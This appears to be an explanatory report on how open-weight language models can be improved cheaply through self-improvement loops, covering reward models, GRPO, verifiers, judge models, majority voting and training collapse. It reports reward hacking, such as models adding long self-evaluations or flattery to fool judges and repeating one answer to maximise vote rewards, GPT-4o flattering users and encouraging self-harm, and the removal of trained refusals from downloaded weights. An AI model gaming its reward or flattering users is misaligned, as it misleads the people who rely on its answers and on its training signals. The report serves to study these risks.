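# Low-Cost Self-Improvement of Open-Weight AI Models Without Human Labelers

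## What is a self-improvement loop, and what did human labelers do before it?

A language model is a program that learns to produce text from a very large number of examples. Its developer then trains it further to follow instructions, solve problems and refuse requests that could lead to harm. For years this further training relied on human labelers, people paid to write, rank or grade answers. Developers can now get some of the same feedback from another model, an automatic check, or the model being trained. A self-improvement loop uses this feedback in repeated rounds. In each round, the model produces attempts, something other than a paid person scores them, and the developer uses the scores to train the model.

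People outside large laboratories can also use self-improvement loops. Many capable models are open-weight, which means that anyone can download, run and alter them, and so can try such a loop on them for good or bad ends. It is an open question how much this lowers the cost for people with little money and few staff to make a downloaded model more dangerous.

### Weights and their publication

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple calculating units that pass numbers to one another. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and training adjusts the weights to improve the output. GPT-3, which OpenAI built in 2020, has 175 billion weights. A model's weights hold everything it has learned, so anyone with the file of weights and a large enough computer can run it.

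Companies that sell access to a model usually keep this file on their own servers, while an open-weight release lets the public download it. Most developers who publish weights keep back the training data and the training process, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, although people often call these models "open source". (The framework is joint work by Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that develops open-weight models.) Anyone with the weights can still change the model without the original training data or process.

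Publishing a model's weights also ends the developer's control over it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it runs on its own servers, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. Developers of open-weight models also cannot monitor how people use the copies, and users can easily switch off any filter shipped with the model.

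Supporters and critics of openness agree on all of this. Thinking Machines Lab had just released two open-weight models when it published *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), which describes safe open-weight models as public goods and release as irreversible. Open weights let researchers examine the model directly, hospitals or firms keep sensitive data on their own machines, and speakers of neglected languages adapt the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats misuse of these models as a shared international concern because the weights spread permanently across borders and their safeguards are relatively easy to remove.

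### Two stages of training

In the first stage, pre-training, the developer trains the model on billions or trillions of examples, from which it learns language, facts and patterns of reasoning. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but does not reliably do what a user asks. No small group could pay for pre-training, but it can start from an open-weight model, which the developer has already paid to pre-train.

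Post-training is everything that comes after pre-training, and it shapes a model's skills, its manner and what it refuses to do. The same report describes it as needing a moderate amount of computing and a great deal of labor, although artificially generated data is reducing the labor. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) puts the pre-training of GPT-3 at 3,640 petaflop/s-days, a unit equal to a thousand trillion calculations a second for a day. The paper's post-training runs on the same model took about 65, less than 2% of that. Developers rely more on post-training today, so the ratio is a poor guide to current models, but it shows why labelers mattered, because they were a large part of the cost that remained after pre-training.

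Fine-tuning means training a finished model further. In the simplest case, the model trains on a chosen set of examples so that it produces more text like them. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts instead of copying examples. Each attempt receives a number called a reward, and training makes attempts with high rewards more likely.

A model is asked "What is 17 times 24?" and answers four times, writing out its working each time. One attempt gives the correct answer, 408, and the others give 398, 418 and 41. A short program compares each result with the known answer and gives a reward of 1 to the correct attempt and 0 to the rest. The training step then adjusts the model's weights slightly, so that the kind of working that led to 408 becomes more likely. One question changes almost nothing, but over tens of thousands of questions the model gets better at calculation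 without anyone showing it how to multiply.

The example depends on having a known answer. A kind letter to a grieving colleague has no known answer for the program to compare it with, so developers relied on human labelers for tasks like this. Labelers also helped build safeguards, which are trained refusals and other measures meant to stop a model from helping with harm. Developers train refusals the same way they train skills, by showing or rewarding them, so refusals are stored in the same weights that anyone who downloads the model can change.

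### From human rankings to automatic scores

InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues built at OpenAI, became the standard example of training on human judgment. The company hired about 40 contractors after a screening test. They wrote good answers as demonstrations, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers. Labelers also ranked the model's answers by quality, ordering between four and nine answers for each of about 33,000 prompts. This was an efficient use of their time because a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons.

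OpenAI then trained a reward model on the rankings. This is a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single score, r. Training fits the scores to the labelers' choices through the formula

P(labeler prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If two answers have equal scores, the probability that a labeler prefers either one is 50%, and a lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to about 73%. In the last stage, the language model wrote answers to another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning trained the language model to write answers that score higher. Labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger.

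The labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. They also taught the model little about refusing harmful instructions, because OpenAI had them prioritize helpfulness during training. Ouyang and colleagues write that perhaps their models' greatest limitation is that they usually follow an instruction even when doing so could lead to real harm.

Anthropic, another AI company, had also collected human labels for harm. Crowdworkers tried to get its models to say something harmful and marked which of two answers was better or worse. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced those labels with a model's judgments. The researchers wrote 16 short principles. A model answered a provocative request, criticised its own answer using one of the principles and rewrote it, and the researchers fine-tuned on the rewritten answers. A model then compared 182,831 pairs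 of answers, using a principle to pick the less harmful one in each. The rest of the process was much like InstructGPT's. Such judgments are called AI feedback, and the model that makes them is called a judge model. Crowdworkers who compared the results found the new assistant at least as harmless as one trained on human labels for harm.

This was a smaller change than it sounds. Bai and colleagues note that in the older method, too, the reward came from a model and not directly from a person. The new method also still relied heavily on people, who supplied 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness and wrote 42,496 of the provocative requests. But for one aspect of behavior, a page of written principles could now replace tens of thousands of labels. The technique does not require good principles, and Bai and colleagues concede that such methods "make it easier to train pernicious systems".

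The next step removed the judge as well, at least for questions with right and wrong answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model called R1 and an experimental forerunner, R1-Zero. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that R1-Zero went straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning, with no demonstrations from labelers. For mathematics problems, as in the multiplication example, the reward was 1 if the answer matched the reference and 0 otherwise. For programming, the system ran the model's code against a set of tests. An automatic check of this sort is called a verifier. Answers in the required format earned a second reward of equal weight. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

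"Without human labelers" means that nobody has to be hired to grade the model's attempts, but the process still depends on human work. Even R1-Zero relied on exam questions and reference answers that people had written. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training because it had no dependable way to check them. R1-Zero's writing was hard to follow and switched between Chinese and English. For R1, the finished product, annotators rewrote samples of the model's reasoning in a more natural style, and people checked the further examples that a model produced by imitating them. A judge model supplied the preferences for helpfulness.

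Some researchers use "self-improvement" only for models that learn without outside supervision. In *Language Model Self-improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation without External Supervision*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2026) had small models grade their own answers because they reasoned that judging a text is easier than writing one. Accuracy on a set of hard reasoning tasks rose from 31.23% to 37.09%, a modest gain compared with R1-Zero's. The rest of this report uses the term more broadly, so the scores in a self-improvement loop may come from a judge model, a verifier or the model itself.

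### Three budgets

Here, "small actor" means a person or group without a laboratory's staff or computing power. A hobbyist and a start-up face very different limits, so the term covers three levels of spending. An individual might pay up to $1,000 out of pocket. A small company, a research group or an organised criminal gang could spend up to $100,000. Spending about $1 million takes serious backing, but is still a tiny fraction of the cost of building a leading model. These are round numbers chosen for convenience.

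These budgets fit loosely with a scheme by Tse and colleagues, who sort users of open-weight models by ability and give no dollar figures. Ordinary users run a model without modifying its weights. Skilled developers modify models on a single machine with public tools, which corresponds roughly to the two lower budgets. Professional teams can retrain a whole model, and a million dollars might support a small team. Above them are large actors with resources like those of the original developer. Money is not the only limit, because the largest open-weight models take substantial computing and expertise even to run, let alone fine-tune. Tse and colleagues expect the risk from those models to lie mainly with well-resourced actors.

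The levels are connected, however. A professional team can alter a model and publish the modified version, which an ordinary user can then download and run directly. Only the team pays for the alteration, and it pays only once.

### Strengthening a model and removing its safeguards

Casper and colleagues distinguish two common worries about altered models: a downstream user may remove safeguards or may add harmful capabilities. Suppose a model declines to help attack a computer network. If it has the skill but was trained to refuse, removing the refusal makes it useful to the attacker. If it lacks the skill, removing the refusal only makes it willing, and somebody still has to strengthen the model before it can help. OpenAI strengthened a model in this way as a test for *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025). Its researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible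 in biology and cybersecurity, and gave it practice in simulated settings where it could browse the web or work through hacking exercises.

The two aims may call for very different amounts of data. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pre-training, whereas refusals mostly come later. Removing refusals could plausibly leave that knowledge intact. Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful examples can undo safety training. If so, labeling for this purpose never cost much, and a cheaper source of labels saves little.

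Strengthening a model by reinforcement learning, by contrast, is possible only with automatic scoring, which requires a reliable check for the skill in question. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 attempts in each, or about 5.3 million scored attempts. Forty contractors could not have graded them in any reasonable time.

In practice the aims can overlap. Fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens a model's refusals, so someone who only wants a more capable model may weaken its safeguards too. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous ability more in larger models. But the two aims have separate costs, so cheap automatic scoring could make a large difference to someone who wants a more capable model but almost none to someone who only wants one that no longer refuses.

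## How can a model be trained without human labels?

A self-improvement loop starts with a set of tasks and a model that can already solve some of them. The training signal can come from a verifier, a judge model, agreement among the model's own answers, or a stronger model whose answers the model being trained copies. The rest of the loop is much the same for the first three sources.

### One round, step by step

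The developer first obtains tasks. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, R1's developer gathered about 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming contest problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. The model then attempts each task several times. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and picks each one partly at random, so its answers to the same question differ. In each training step, R1-Zero answered 32 questions 16 times each.

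Scoring comes next. Suppose a model answers "What is 17 times 24?" eight times, and a program finds the correct result, 408, at the end of three answers. Those three get a reward of 1 and the other five get 0. DeepSeek's method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), converts each reward r into an advantage, which measures how well an answer did compared with the rest of its group:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.

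The mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375. The standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are, is the square root of 0.375 × 0.625, or about 0.484. A correct answer therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.375) / 0.484, about +1.29, and a wrong one has (0 − 0.375) / 0.484, about −0.77.

The update then makes the tokens in the three correct answers slightly more likely and those in the wrong answers slightly less likely. Larger advantages cause larger changes. GRPO limits the size of each update and penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy. The updated model then answers the next batch of questions, and the process repeats. An older method trained a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict rewards. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead, which saves memory and computation.

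*OR Else* (2026) notes that the exact advantages depend on how the standard deviation is calculated. Dividing by seven instead of eight in that calculation gives about +1.21 and −0.72. Some researchers don't divide by the standard deviation at all. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by it has the side effect of giving extra weight to groups in which nearly all the answers are correct or nearly all are wrong. For example, if only one answer in eight is correct, its advantage is about +2.65.

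If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a variant of GRPO that discards such groups. The tasks must therefore suit the model's current level, and a weak model cannot learn this way from problems it never solves.

### Verifiers

The score in the arithmetic example came from a verifier, which needs a reference answer or some other mechanical test of success. Verifiers work well for code, multiple-choice questions and mathematics problems with short final answers.

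Building tests to check a model's code can take some work. DeepSeek collected 5,151 problems from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder, two programming contest sites whose original test cases are not public. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote programs that generated candidate tests. The company then ran existing solutions on these tests, discarded the tests that correct solutions failed, and selected those that exposed flaws in incorrect solutions.

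A verifier can miss errors. If it checks only the final answer, it gives full reward to a solution that reaches the right answer through two errors that cancel out. A program that passes every test may still fail on an input that nobody tried. Some checks are also slow. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because evaluating each attempt took so long.

For open-ended writing, a mechanical score can be a poor training reward. *SERL* (Ou, Zheng et al., 2026) trained one model to summarize news articles by rewarding overlap with human-written summaries. A second model, which learned from its own judgments, wrote summaries about five times as long and won about 99% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o. Model judges tend to favor longer texts, so the true gap may be smaller.

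### Judge models and written criteria

A judge model can score tasks that have no reference answer. Developers often give it a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a good answer. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward as a weighted sum:

r = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K,

where each s is the judge's score on one criterion and each w is that criterion's weight. Suppose the task is to explain to a ten-year-old why the moon changes shape. The rubric might give three points for the right cause, one for avoiding technical words and one for staying under 150 words. An answer that explains the cause correctly in 200 plain words earns four points out of five, or 0.8. The rewards for a group of such answers go into the same advantage formula as before.

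Anthropic applied one fixed set of principles, its constitution, to every request. Many newer systems use separate criteria for each task, often written with a model's help. Shan and Shao report that the makers of the Chinese models Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 describe using such criteria, though often in little detail.

A judge can also compare two answers and pick the better one, as in the Constitutional AI work by Bai and colleagues. The developer then trains a reward model on these choices by minimizing the pairwise preference loss:

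L = −ln [1 / (1 + e^−(r_chosen − r_rejected))].

The expression in brackets is the probability formula that OpenAI fitted to its labelers' rankings. If the reward model scores both answers equally, the loss is about 0.69. It falls to 0.31 when the chosen answer scores one point higher than the other and rises to 1.31 when it scores one point lower. The calculation is the same whether a person or a model chose the answer, so a developer can replace human labelers without changing this part of the training.

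DeepSeek trained R1's reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers judged by its DeepSeek-V3 model. V3 compared each pair four times with the answers in random order, and the company kept only the pairs with a clear average preference. It also kept the chosen and rejected answers similar in length overall, so that the reward model would not learn to prefer long ones.

These precautions are needed because judges have biases. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Noise tends to cancel out over thousands of answers, but bias does not, so the model learns to produce whatever the judge overrates, which could be length, flattery or an assurance that the answer meets every criterion. According to *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*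 (2026), earlier researchers had seen models add long self-evaluations that fooled the judge.

One way to detect the problem is to have a stronger judge from another model family grade the same answers during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) treats a widening gap between the two judges' scores as the sign of the problem, though the stronger judge can also be wrong. DeepSeek used preference rewards in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage, because it found that longer training on them could lead the model to exploit the reward model.

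### Learning from one's own judgments

A model might learn by grading its own work, without a stronger judge, if judging is easier than writing. Pang and colleagues tested this premise by asking three sizes of FLAN-T5, an open-weight model from Google, to write sentences containing given words such as "dog", "frisbee", "catch" and "throw". Each model then said whether its sentences had used all the words correctly. People accepted 27%, 39% and 60% of the sentences from the smallest, middle and largest models, respectively. The models' yes-or-no verdicts were right 42%, 54% and 66% of the time.

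This is weaker evidence than it looks, because random guessing gets half of yes-or-no verdicts right. The smallest model would have done far better by always answering "no", since 73% of its sentences were wrong. Only the largest model did better than it would have by giving the same answer every time, with 66% of its verdicts right instead of 60%.

The training results are more convincing. In the main experiment, a FLAN-T5 model with 780 million weights answered unlabeled questions, and a frozen copy of the same model judged each answer correct or incorrect, for a reward of 1 or 0. As mentioned earlier, this method, Reinforcement Learning Contemplation, raised average accuracy from 31.23% to 37.09%, measured over 12 reasoning tasks. Training on the true answers instead raised it to about 43.9%, so self-grading achieved a little under half of that gain.

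Newer models also improved. Accuracy on school mathematics rose by 15% for a Llama model with 3 billion weights, and accuracy on programming rose by 14% for a Qwen model of the same size. The skills carried over less well to other tasks. When Pang and colleagues trained the 780-million-weight model on eight tasks and tested it on five others, its average score on those five rose from 39.3% to 40.9%.

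Ou and colleagues applied self-judging to general requests, summaries and stories. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 8 billion weights, as both writer and judge. It wrote four answers to each request and compared every pair four times, swapping the order in half of the comparisons because model judges often favor one position. An answer's reward depended on how often it won. The judge earned a reward for each verdict that agreed with the overall ranking. Only comparisons between answers of similar length counted, and shorter winners earned more.

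On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general requests, the model's length-adjusted win rate rose from 52.37% to 59.90%. Qwen3-32B, which is four times as large, scored 62.16%. Most of the gain depended on two details of the judging. The model reached only 54.50% without the judge's own reward and 54.01% without the swapped order. When the researchers removed the length rule from the training on summaries, the average output quickly grew past 1,000 tokens, compared with about 600 under the rule.

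Models also graded the final tests, since AlpacaEval uses a model as its evaluator and GPT-4o compared the summaries and stories. The judge's reward measured consistency, not accuracy, so a judge that always preferred confident-sounding answers would have received the full reward. The study therefore shows that a model can train itself to produce answers that other models prefer, though human readers might like those answers less.

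### Agreement and confidence

A model can also supply a training signal without judging any answers. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) divides such signals into agreement across several answers and confidence within one. The usual form of agreement is a majority vote, in which a program treats the most common final answer as correct. If three of the eight attempts at 17 times 24 give 408 and no other number appears more than twice, the program gives the same rewards a verifier would. If four of them give 398, it rewards those four wrong answers instead.

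A reward based on the model's confidence requires only questions. It is calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to tokens as it writes, and it is high when the model puts most of the probability on very few tokens at each step.

Voting needs final answers that a program can compare, which rules out essays and mathematical proofs. *SeRL* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that many factual questions would work if rewritten as multiple choice. It also reports training two small models on the same competition mathematics problems, once with the true answers and once with majority votes. On a separate test of 500 problems, the Llama model scored 49.7% after training on true answers and 49.8% after training on votes, while the Qwen model scored 74.8% and 75.4%. But the models started at 47.6% and 74.2%, so even training on true answers improved them little, and the test could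 hardly have shown a large difference between the two methods.

Neither signal is checked against correct answers, so when the majority is wrong, training rewards the error. Voting can still work because each update combines many questions. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) found in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that unrelated mistakes largely cancel out across a batch. They expect voting to fail when a model repeats the same misconception on many questions.

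Confidence is also a poor training signal for writing. The self-judging model from Ou and colleagues beat a confidence-trained one in 86% of comparisons between summaries. They argue that this is because confidence training pushes a model toward its most probable text, whereas good writing needs variety.

### Copying a stronger model

Distillation trains a model on examples instead of scores. A stronger model, the teacher, answers a set of tasks, and the developer fine-tunes a weaker model, the student, to reproduce those answers. In a programming task, the student trains on every token of a complete working program, whereas a verifier would only show whether the student's own code had passed. The student can therefore learn from problems it has never solved. With GRPO, it learns nothing from a problem when all eight attempts in a group fail, because every advantage is zero.

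A model can be trained on a teacher model's outputs for almost any task the teacher does well, including writing. However, Fang and colleagues point out that highly capable models are not always available to act as teachers. DeepSeek used R1 to train several smaller models, which it also published. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, these smaller models reason better than their ordinary instruction-following versions.

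The student model also learns the teacher's mistakes, so developers often filter the teacher's answers before training on them. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on solutions from R1-Zero, keeping only those that were readable and had correct final answers.

A student can also fail to learn some of what its teacher can do. DeepSeek measured a win rate of 87.6% for R1 on AlpacaEval 2.0, while Ou and colleagues measured 54.06% for a student with 70 billion weights and 41.76% for one with 32 billion. The two tests may have differed in detail, but a gap this wide suggests that the students fell well short of R1 on everyday requests.

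Distillation can even happen by accident. DeepSeek pre-trained the base model behind R1 on ordinary web pages and e-books without deliberately adding text written by models, but then noticed that some of those pages contained a significant number of answers from OpenAI's models.

### Loops that write their own tasks

A model can also write the tasks. Fang and colleagues began with only 500 mathematics problems. At every training step, the model read a few of them and some it had recently written, then wrote new ones in the same style. A filter removed near-copies, problems that referred to pictures, and unusually long or short problems. The model then answered each remaining problem several times, and a majority vote among its answers determined the rewards.

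The filter also dropped problems on which the answers agreed almost completely or hardly at all. Without this step, the Llama model learned to end with the answer 0 on every question, because unanimous answers always win the vote. Its score on the 500-problem test fell to 11.6%.

With all the filters in place, the Llama model improved from 47.6% to 52.6% over three rounds of training on self-written problems. One round of training on 7,500 human-written problems with true answers brought it to 49.7%, which is higher than the 48.6% it reached after one round on self-written problems but lower than its score after three. The Qwen model improved from 74.2% to 75.8%. On a broad test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, the gains were much smaller, from 34.0% to 35.1% for Llama and from 57.3% to 57.4% for Qwen.

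In some systems, the model that writes the tasks also earns rewards. In R-Zero, described by He and colleagues, one model proposes problems and another solves them. The proposer earns the most when the solver is about 50% sure of its answer. This is a sensible target under the advantage formula because rewards are most spread out when half of a group's answers earn them, and every answer then has an advantage of +1 or −1.

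Ordinary software can also write tasks. Part of DeepSeek's logic set consists of artificially generated puzzles whose answers a program can check, so no vote is needed. However, these puzzles are limited to the kinds of problems that someone has worked out how to generate automatically.

### The human work that remains

People wrote most of the text that these models learned from in pre-training. DeepSeek-V3, the starting point for R1, was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, including a good deal of mathematics and code. *DeepSeek-R1* credits this material for the base model's ability to produce plausible solutions. Reinforcement learning could then pick out the good ones and make them more common.

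Judges also depend on earlier human work. Google had fine-tuned FLAN-T5 on a large collection of tasks, many with answers written or labeled by people, before Pang and colleagues used it as a judge. Developers had also trained the Llama and Qwen models to follow instructions before the experiment with self-written problems. Even a judge that grades only its own answers relies on what it learned about good answers from that training.

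Verifiers draw on human work too. DeepSeek's training data included 8,000 bug-fixing problems from real software projects, each with a description of the fault and a set of tests. For the contest problems, the company needed existing correct solutions to check the tests its model had generated. Where it had no reliable signal, it had people annotate examples and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps.

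Someone also has to choose the tasks, and that choice largely determines what the model gets better at. Fang and colleagues started with 500 problems, all of them mathematical. On the broad test, the Llama model improved in science and in law, where many questions depend on logical reasoning, but stayed about the same in social science.

Much of this work is already done when a small actor downloads a model. The weights reflect the pre-training text and the developer's own post-training, the model can be used to grade its own answers, and many exam and contest problems are public. The actor still has to find tasks for the skill it wants to train and a reliable way to recognize success. Both are easy to get for school mathematics, but much harder in fields without public problem sets or automatic tests.

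## How far do these loops go before they stall?

A self-improvement loop helps only as long as better answers earn higher rewards. A verifier with reliable reference answers can meet this condition for a long time, as it did over the 10,400 steps of R1-Zero's training. When the reward comes from the model's own majority vote, accuracy can rise just as fast at first and then collapse.

### From agreement to collapse

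Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, followed such a loop past its peak. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open-weight mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. At each step, the model answered each of 16 problems 32 times, and a majority vote among the 32 answers determined the rewards for that problem. For comparison, they also trained the same model on the true answers.

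They repeated this with three sets of problems: 12,000 from MATH, a standard collection of competition mathematics; 919 from past AIME competitions; and 17,398 from a harder set called DAPO. They tested the model on three other sets of competition problems that it had not trained on.

The self-trained model's best score was about twice the original model's, whichever dataset it trained on. With MATH and AIME, this roughly matched the best result from training on true answers. With DAPO, the score peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the final score from training on true answers. It then fell, while the model trained on true answers kept improving slowly. At 16 problems a step, the self-trained model had seen fewer than 10,000 problems by its peak, so the decline began before it had gone through the dataset once. Training on MATH for more than two passes also ended in collapse.

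The model's reward jumped just as its test accuracy fell. When the researchers read its responses, they found strings of nearly random tokens followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. Repeating one answer earns the maximum reward under the voting rule, as it did for the Llama model that ended every self-written problem with 0.

A single update shows how an error takes hold. Suppose a model answers "What is 17 times 24?" eight times. Five attempts give 398, which is wrong, and three give the correct answer, 408. The vote treats 398 as correct, so those five attempts get a reward of 1 and the other three get 0. The mean reward is 5/8, or 0.625. In the simplest form of the method, the advantage is the reward minus the mean:

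398 (wrong): 1 − 0.625 = +0.375

408 (correct): 0 − 0.625 = −0.625

The update therefore makes the wrong answer more likely and the correct one less likely. A verifier would have reversed the signs, giving +0.625 to each correct attempt and −0.375 to each wrong one. If six of the next eight attempts give 398, those six each get +0.25 and the other two get −0.75, which makes the wrong answer even more likely. Once all eight attempts give 398, every advantage is zero, and the model keeps giving the wrong answer.

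Voting still helps at first because the majority answer is often more accurate than a single attempt. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer the rest of the time. The majority of nine attempts is then right about 73% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 27% of the time. Training on votes therefore tends to make a model consistently give the answer it already gave most often, whether or not that answer is correct.

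Stopping training early avoids the collapse, and choosing when to stop takes only a few labels. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of the DAPO problems, about 174, with their true answers and tracked the model's accuracy on them. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so this small sample was enough to choose the stopping point.

The researchers also tried fixing the answers in advance. The original model voted once on every problem, and training used those stored votes throughout. This was much more stable than the ordinary loop and reached about the same accuracy. The model can no longer earn reward by giving the same answer to every problem, because the stored votes do not change to match it.

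### Tasks of the right difficulty

The collapse seems to come sooner on harder problems. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on only the easiest third of DAPO, it kept improving over three passes through the data and performed about as well as a model trained on the whole set with true answers. Selecting the problems with the largest majorities also worked, so true answers were not needed to find easy ones. The researchers suspect that, on hard problems, learning to give consistent answers is easier for a model than learning the mathematics.

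A model eventually stops learning from a fixed set of easy problems, however. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Path of Self-Evolving Large Language Models*, tried to raise the difficulty as the model improved by having it write its own tasks. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a programming model with 3 billion weights, wrote short Python programs in one role and predicted their output in the other. Running each program gave the true output, so the loop had a verifier without a person supplying answers.

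The task-writing role also had to predict how often the solver would succeed. Its reward was

R = 1 − |actual success rate − predicted success rate|,

with a further point for using the required format. If it predicted five correct answers out of eight and the solver managed two, R was 1 − 0.375, or 0.625. This formula rewards knowing how hard a task is and does not by itself favor hard tasks. A trivial program with a prediction of eight out of eight would earn full marks. R-Zero, by contrast, directly rewards tasks that the solver gets right about half the time.

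The solver failed every attempt at some tasks, so it could learn nothing from them by itself. The system rated these tasks by their predicted difficulty and by how unfamiliar they were to the solver, compared with other recent tasks. It then sent a few of the most promising to a stronger model and trained the solver on that model's correct solutions. This added less than 1.2% more data.

The model's scores on mathematics benchmarks rose by an average of 53.8% relative to the original model's, although all its training tasks were about code. The gain was 29.8% on MATH500 and 82.4% on the harder OlympiadBench. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, it was 22.3%. Relative gains look large when the starting score is low. For example, a rise from 10% to 18% is an 80% gain. Some of the improvement may have come from learning to set out answers properly, which models with little post-training often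 do badly.

Zhang and colleagues expect a loop without outside help to stagnate because, once the model has used up what it knows, its new tasks stop getting harder and the solver has nothing left to learn from them. They describe such loops as fundamentally constrained by the base model's abilities, and their remedy was to bring in a stronger model.

### Larger systems in 2026

Developers have since extended these loops beyond the model's weights. When a model works as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps, ordinary software called a harness gives it instructions, runs its tools and reads its answers. In SIA, a system from the company Hexo Labs, a second model improves both the harness and the weights.

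*SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) started from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a closed model from Anthropic, read the full log of each run and then either rewrote the harness or started a round of reinforcement learning on the weights. In all three reported tasks, it began with the harness and turned to the weights when progress stopped.

| Task | Start | Earlier best by others | Harness changes only | Harness and weights |
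|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the charge in Chinese criminal cases (accuracy) | 13.5% | 45.0% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
| Writing a fast program for a graphics chip (microseconds, lower is better) | about 14,300 | 1,161 | 12,483 | 1,017 |
| Restoring missing values in gene-activity data (score, higher is better) | 0.048 | 0.240 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

The speed result is the most convincing because the aim was a fast program for a fixed calculation, and a timer measures that directly. The legal result is weaker because the model wrote programs to classify cases during training, and the system scored them on the same 913 test cases used to measure final accuracy. Part of the last 20 points may therefore reflect a fit to those particular cases rather than a better grasp of the charges.

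Hebbar and colleagues trained the weights on H100 data-center chips but do not report the total computing used. Their loop relied on a capable closed model to direct it, so the results do not show what gpt-oss-120b could have done on its own.

Frontis-MA1, from the company Frontis.AI and Tsinghua University, applies the same idea to machine-learning engineering, the work of building and testing models for a given dataset. Its 35-billion-weight version started from Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes 5,758 training tasks, most of them generated automatically from datasets and past competitions on Kaggle, a machine-learning contest site. In each task, the model writes a program, an isolated computer runs it, and a scoring script compares the program's predictions with hidden answers.

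The training taught four operations: drafting a program, improving it, repairing it, and combining two programs into one. It began with distillation, using 26,259 examples that had passed checks by execution, with stronger models as teachers. Reinforcement learning followed. In a competition only the best program counts, so the developers replaced GRPO's formula with one that strongly favors the best attempt in a group:

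A = e^(βr) / (average of e^(βr) over the other attempts) − 1.

Here r is an attempt's reward, and β sets how strongly the formula favors the attempts with the highest rewards. Suppose three programs get a reward of 0.2 and one gets 0.8. GRPO gives the best program an advantage of about +1.73 and the others about −0.58. With β set to 3 for illustration, the new formula gives the best program about +5.05 and the others about −0.63.

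The main test, MLE-Bench Lite, consists of 22 Kaggle competitions that the developers kept out of the training tasks. Each system could run programs for 12 hours per competition on one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, limited to half its usual memory. Over three runs of each competition, or 66 results, the original Qwen model would have won a medal in 26 (39.39%) and Frontis-MA1 in 40 (60.61%), both using the same search software. A 30-billion-weight version, trained the same way from an older Qwen model, had a medal rate of 53.03%, up from 34.85% before the training.

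Better search software raised the 35-billion-weight model's score to 71.21%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 68.18% with Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.6 Sol and the far larger open-weight Kimi K3 both scored 72.73%. With specialized training and software, a small open-weight model can therefore come close to leading systems in a narrow field. The 12-hour limit covers only the programs being tested. Running the model that writes them takes more hardware, and a full evaluation of 66 results takes up to 792 hours on the graphics card.

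The gains partly carried over to NatureBench Lite, where agents try to match or beat results from ten published scientific studies. With the same search software, Frontis-MA1 matched the published result in seven of the ten, compared with five for the original model. A difference of two tasks is weak evidence of improvement.

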